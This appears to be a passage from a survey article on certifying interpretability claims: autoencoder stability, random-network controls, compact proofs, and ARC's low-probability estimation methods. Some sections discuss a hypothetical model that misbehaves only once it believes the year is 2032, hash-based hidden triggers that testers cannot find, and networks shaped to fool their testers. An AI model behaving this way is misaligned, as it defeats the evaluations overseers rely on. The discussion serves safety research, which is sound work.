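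*SAGE* (2025) compares its descriptions with Neuronpedia's fairly, because it uses GPT-5 to write both and tests both on the same sentences. But it samples only ten latents per layer. If eight of those ten descriptions were good, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of good descriptions in the layer would run from 44% to 97%.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests a more ambitious description, that a latent detects reasoning. The researchers took the 100 latents that seemed to fit this description best in each of several models and layers, found the words that activated each one most, and inserted those words into text that contained no reasoning. The words alone significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

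A latent that responds to "therefore" will appear to detect reasoning in ordinary text, because the two usually occur together. Testing more ordinary text would only make the wrong description look better supported. The inserted words let the test separate the word from the reasoning. However, the 90% figure includes latents that responded only weakly, and a latent may respond to both the word and its context, so the test doesn't prove that all of these descriptions are wrong.

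### Retraining the autoencoder

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different sets of latents, even if only their random starting weights (the seed) differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each latent in one autoencoder with a counterpart in another. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two latents was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder weights, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction.

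Two autoencoders with 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and was lower for larger autoencoders.

Many of the latents that didn't reappear had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. That description is accurate for the latent, but it would be wrong as a claim that the language model itself has a unit for such abbreviations. Testing the description on more text would never reveal that error.

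To support the larger claim, a researcher has to sample training runs, and the zero-failure calculation also applies to them. If a latent is missing from eight other autoencoders, its chance of appearing in the next one is at most 31%, at 95% confidence. After 95 autoencoders without it, the limit is 3%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

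| Type of autoencoder | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Share of activation variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 64 active latents | 52% | 10% | 0.89 |
| JumpReLU, about 58 active | 62% | 3% | 0.88 |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty, about 62 active | 81% | 0.3% | 0.83 |

TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active, while JumpReLU ones learn a separate threshold for each latent. These results suggest more stability than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies used different models and different rules for matching latents. With more training data, the unstable share of the TopK latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens rather than falling to zero.

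Unstable latents affect the network's predictions less than stable ones do. Removing them barely changed GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower firing rate. Their descriptions also tend to be about punctuation and fragments of words. Given only a latent's description, GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether the latent was stable.

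Together, however, the unstable latents cover much the same part of activation space in every run. Each autoencoder seems to divide that region along different axes. A claim about the whole region would therefore still hold after retraining, even though a claim about any single unstable latent does not.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Descriptions should also score poorly when a network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. A language model described and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. Scores for the random copies were often close to those for the trained models, especially for the larger models. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data made no qualitative difference.

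The researchers also ran a control in which every token got new random numbers each time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. In an ordinary random network, each token always enters as the same numbers, and the random layers preserve enough of that consistency for an autoencoder to find latents that fire on a single word. In one untrained model, a latent fired on the word "papers", and its description was correct.

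The test was therefore valid for judging descriptions, but a well-described latent does not necessarily show something the network learned. The variety of tokens that activate a latent was a better measure of learning, since it grew from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones. Stability across seeds also distinguished trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although descriptions could still score highly.

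*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every result with results from randomised networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. More inputs fix only the first, which is too little data. The other three are a poor fit, several explanations that fit equally well, and a measurement of something other than what the claim is about.

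The proposed test runs the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Classifiers on every layer did much better than guessing, but the trained network's results did not differ significantly from those of 20 randomized copies on any layer. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech instead, the results differed significantly only on the middle layers.

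Here the sample size is the number of random networks. With 20 random networks, the p-value can't go below 1/21, or about 4.8%, however many reviews the classifier processes. Testing all 12 of BERT's layers at a joint 5% level with the union bound lowers the threshold for each layer to 5%/12, or about 0.42%, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach.

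## What sampling cannot certify, and the alternatives

Repeating a test on new data shows whether a result is stable, but not what happens on inputs too rare to appear in either test. If n inputs produce no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A million inputs without a mistake are therefore consistent with a rate of three per million, and ruling out a deviation that occurs once in a billion inputs takes about three billion inputs.

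Labelling that many passages is impractical. At half a cent per 100 judgements, it would cost $150,000 for one description, and a labeller who is wrong once in a thousand would wrongly flag about three million passages. A program can do the labelling if the event is easy to recognise, such as a particular word in the output, but the network still has to process every input. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, considers a limit of a billion forward passes. An event with a probability of one in a billion has a 37% chance of never occurring in that many passes, yet a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about once a day.

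### Average cases and every case

If the checker can test enough inputs, sampling can certify that a description is wrong on at most one input in a billion from D, because this is a claim about an average over D. As the hat functions in ReLU networks showed, random sampling can't certify that the description is never wrong, since that claim covers every input.

The distinction matters most when the inputs change after the test. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. A certificate that it misbehaves on less than one input in a billion could be correct for today's text, even though the model could misbehave on every input in 2032.

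Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. Some triggers are practically impossible to find. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string, is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If a network misbehaves only on inputs whose hash starts with a long run of zeros, a tester will probably never find such an input.

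### Running every input

A checker who runs every possible input gets an exact answer, with no ε or δ. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and running them all took about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per model. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the inputs. The researchers chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence length for which they could feasibly run every input, since a fifth number would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

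Ordinary text has far too many possible inputs to test them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token passages. Enumeration can still work for a component that depends on only a few features. *Competing with sampling*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which develops theoretical methods for AI safety, describes a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs whose output depends only on the first ten. Checking that circuit takes only 1,024 runs, but someone first has to prove that the other 90 inputs never matter. A junta test can't prove this, because a circuit can pass even if those inputs matter in a small share of cases.

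### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. The usual technique calculates limits on the value of each neuron in a layer, then uses them to calculate the limits for the next layer. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its activation then lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so if the firing threshold is zero, the neuron fires for every input in the region.

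The limits can become too wide to be useful. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network adds two terms that depend on the same yes-or-no feature. The terms are −2 and 3 when the feature is absent, and 3 and −2 when it is present, so their sum is always 1. A program that bounds each term separately must allow for both being −2, so its lower limit for the sum is −4.

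A verifier can avoid such errors by splitting the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron is on and one where it is off. But 50 undecided neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases. Refaeli and colleagues note that verification is NP-hard in general, although verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years.

In the worst case, it takes an exponential number of verification runs to prove that a given set of input features is the smallest that fixes the network's decision, however the other features vary within the region. Refaeli and colleagues avoid this by using a different kind of network, which adds up the outputs of small networks, each of which takes a chosen group of features as input. With a stricter definition of what it means to fix the decision, the number of verification rounds for these networks grows only linearly.

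Verifiers can handle the small image classifiers in which Hadad, Katz and Bassan certified circuits, but not large language models. A verifier also needs a mathematically defined region of inputs, such as all images close to a given one. No one can define "all text that is not about chess" this way, so a verifier can't directly check the chess description.

### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove how accurate their transformers were without running every input. Each model had one attention head and about 8,300 weights. They found from the weights that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

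Their proofs have two parts. One is a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that the program's answer never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. Nearly all the length of a proof comes from running the program, so they measured length in arithmetic operations.

The explanation makes the program shorter. If this type of model is right on certain simple sequences, it is provably also right on the more complicated ones built from the same numbers. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Considering parts of the model separately and assuming the worst about each gives even shorter proofs, which don't have to go through all combinations of three numbers.

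| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only simple sequences ("cubic") | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Consider parts separately ("sub-cubic") | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses another 25 points. The last row shows the same problem as the verification example. When two terms depend on the same number, bounding them separately allows that number to have a different value in each. The correction moves most of the second term's dependence on the shared number into the first term before bounding either.

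*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, because a more accurate explanation allows a tighter guarantee and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this, as proofs of the same type tended to give tighter guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

But the explanation can be right even if the guarantee is weak. It ignores the effect of a number's position on the attention the number receives. Setting that effect to zero left the models' accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%. A proof, however, has to allow for the most harm the effect could do.

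These allowances add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices that the model multiplies together, the actual error was small, but the worst-case error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in networks with more layers. One remedy they suggest is replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behavior, which is ARC's approach.

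### Rare outputs of language models

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarizes ARC's first comparison, in 2024, of methods for estimating very small probabilities. The tests used language models with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random text, the researchers chose 256 tokens that the model would output with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities using about as much computation as 65,000 forward passes. A random sample of that size would usually not contain a given token.

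The two best methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that made the chosen output more likely. One changed the probability of each input token separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, and did better on the larger models.

A third method split each of the model's recorded final activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples gave over four billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

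Importance sampling needs at least one input that produces the output. If a model returns the hash of its input, nobody can find an input for a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random. ARC was therefore more interested in methods that use the network's internal workings, even though those methods did worse in the comparison. The test was also much simpler than the problem ARC cares about. Its input tokens were independent of each other, and the unwanted output was a single token, which a filter could easily block.

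Hilton explains that with a good estimator, people testing the model that waits for 2032 would no longer need to write a convincing article. They could randomise the details they were unsure about, such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the articles would be convincing by chance. The estimator would then have to detect the small probability of misbehaviour across all the articles.

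### The matching sampling principle

In an example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. The checker then needs about three million samples to estimate the three probabilities, instead of 10¹⁸ to observe a catastrophe. But this result depends on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

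ARC's more general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It says that every network architecture has an estimator that can match random sampling, given the network's weights and an explanation of how they work. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. In the time it takes to run about 1/ε² inputs, the estimator must find the network's average output with

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output,

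which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random inputs.

An explanation could meet this standard by stating the average. To prevent this, the full version gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. There are too many contexts for the explanation to list all the answers.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network with n yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries, while a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling estimates the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ until it receives an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

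ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have no structure to exploit. It expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### Wide random networks

The main result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the previous layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates such a network's average output over normally distributed random inputs without running the network on any of them.

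For example, if a neuron's weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average ReLU activation is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 3,400 random draws.

In a wide network, each weighted sum adds up many small contributions, so it is approximately normally distributed. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer from the one before. It describes these distributions with cumulants, of which the first-order ones are the neurons' averages, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm approximates the activation function with a polynomial to calculate how the function changes the distribution.

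Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/n^K, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The computation required rises quickly with K. A layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order cumulants, counting every ordering, but the best version of the algorithm stores them in a much more compact form.

Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers, this version takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n² and the activation functions to be polynomials. For ReLU, the evidence comes from experiments with widths of 4 to 256 and depths of 2 to 12 hidden layers. At a width of 256, the results were:

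| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling with fourth-order cumulants |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC acknowledges that its programs often take longer than sampling in practice because it hasn't optimised them.

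The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's weighted sum exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs. Their typical relative error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. A random sample of 5,695 inputs has a 1% chance of containing such an event, and sampling would need about six million inputs to reach the same error.

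The main weakness of ARC's methods is that they work less well on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. ARC launched a public contest to improve on its methods, and the first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey from August 2026, puts the advantage of ARC's third-order method at 46-fold with four layers but only 1.3-fold with 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory.

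The best published entries all ran inputs through the network. Two teams independently replaced random inputs with the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. Layer-by-layer calculation was more useful as a correction to sampling than as a replacement for it, and in one entry the correction made sampling about 2.4 times more efficient. The teams at the top of the leaderboard published nothing, so the survey can't show which method was best overall.

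### Random networks are not trained ones

These results are for networks with random weights, which nobody needs to certify. ARC replies that every network starts out random, so the results could be the first step of an argument by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

That step is much harder because low-order cumulants capture most of what matters in a random network, but training can make particular high-order ones important. The estimator would need an explanation that specifies which ones to track. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. For these networks, the explanation supplies the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, but ARC had not found an efficient way to calculate the average from them in every case.

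Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

A researcher at ARC wrote in June 2026 that the group didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into an explanation, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, the group's new executive director gives a less than 50% chance that finding explanations is roughly as easy as training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

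### Estimates without proofs

A sampling certificate holds for any fixed network, because the randomness comes from the checker's choice of inputs. In the theorems of Wu and colleagues, the weights are random instead. If the average squared error over random networks is ε², at most 1% of them can have an error above 10ε, but the error of a particular trained network could be far larger. A compact proof gives a guarantee for the particular network, but that guarantee may be too loose to use.

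ARC accepts that its estimators rely on unproven assumptions, such as the independence of two quantities. It replies that when an assumption fails badly, there is a structural reason, and an explanation can include that reason. This claim is itself a conjecture, and it doesn't help a checker who has an incomplete explanation and no way to know what is missing.

The estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation either. ARC argues that this is acceptable if the program that writes the explanation observes the whole training process and is accurate on average over training runs. Requiring verification could multiply the running time by the number of weights. Without verification, an outside auditor who doesn't trust the developer would have little reason to accept the estimate.

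Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If someone did this to a network, studying the weights would not help an auditor who had only the finished network. ARC again proposes to observe training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

### Explanations that people can't read

Most interpretability researchers want explanations that a person can understand. ARC expects its explanations to be as long as the list of weights and possibly just as incomprehensible. It considers this acceptable because an algorithm will process the explanations, and people need only the resulting estimate.

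Such an estimate could still check a description that people can read. If a second network labels each passage as about chess or not, the share of passages on which f(x) ≠ c(x) is the average output of the two networks combined, which is the kind of quantity ARC wants to estimate. The result would depend on how the second network labels passages, just as an ordinary certificate depends on its labeller.

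The estimator would also need a mathematical description of the passages, and nobody has an exact one for real text. ARC proposes learning the distribution of inputs from samples and analysing only the network mechanistically. It argues that sampling is safe for the inputs because nobody has optimised the world's data to fool a network's testers, whereas training may have shaped the network to do so. As of June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on this part.
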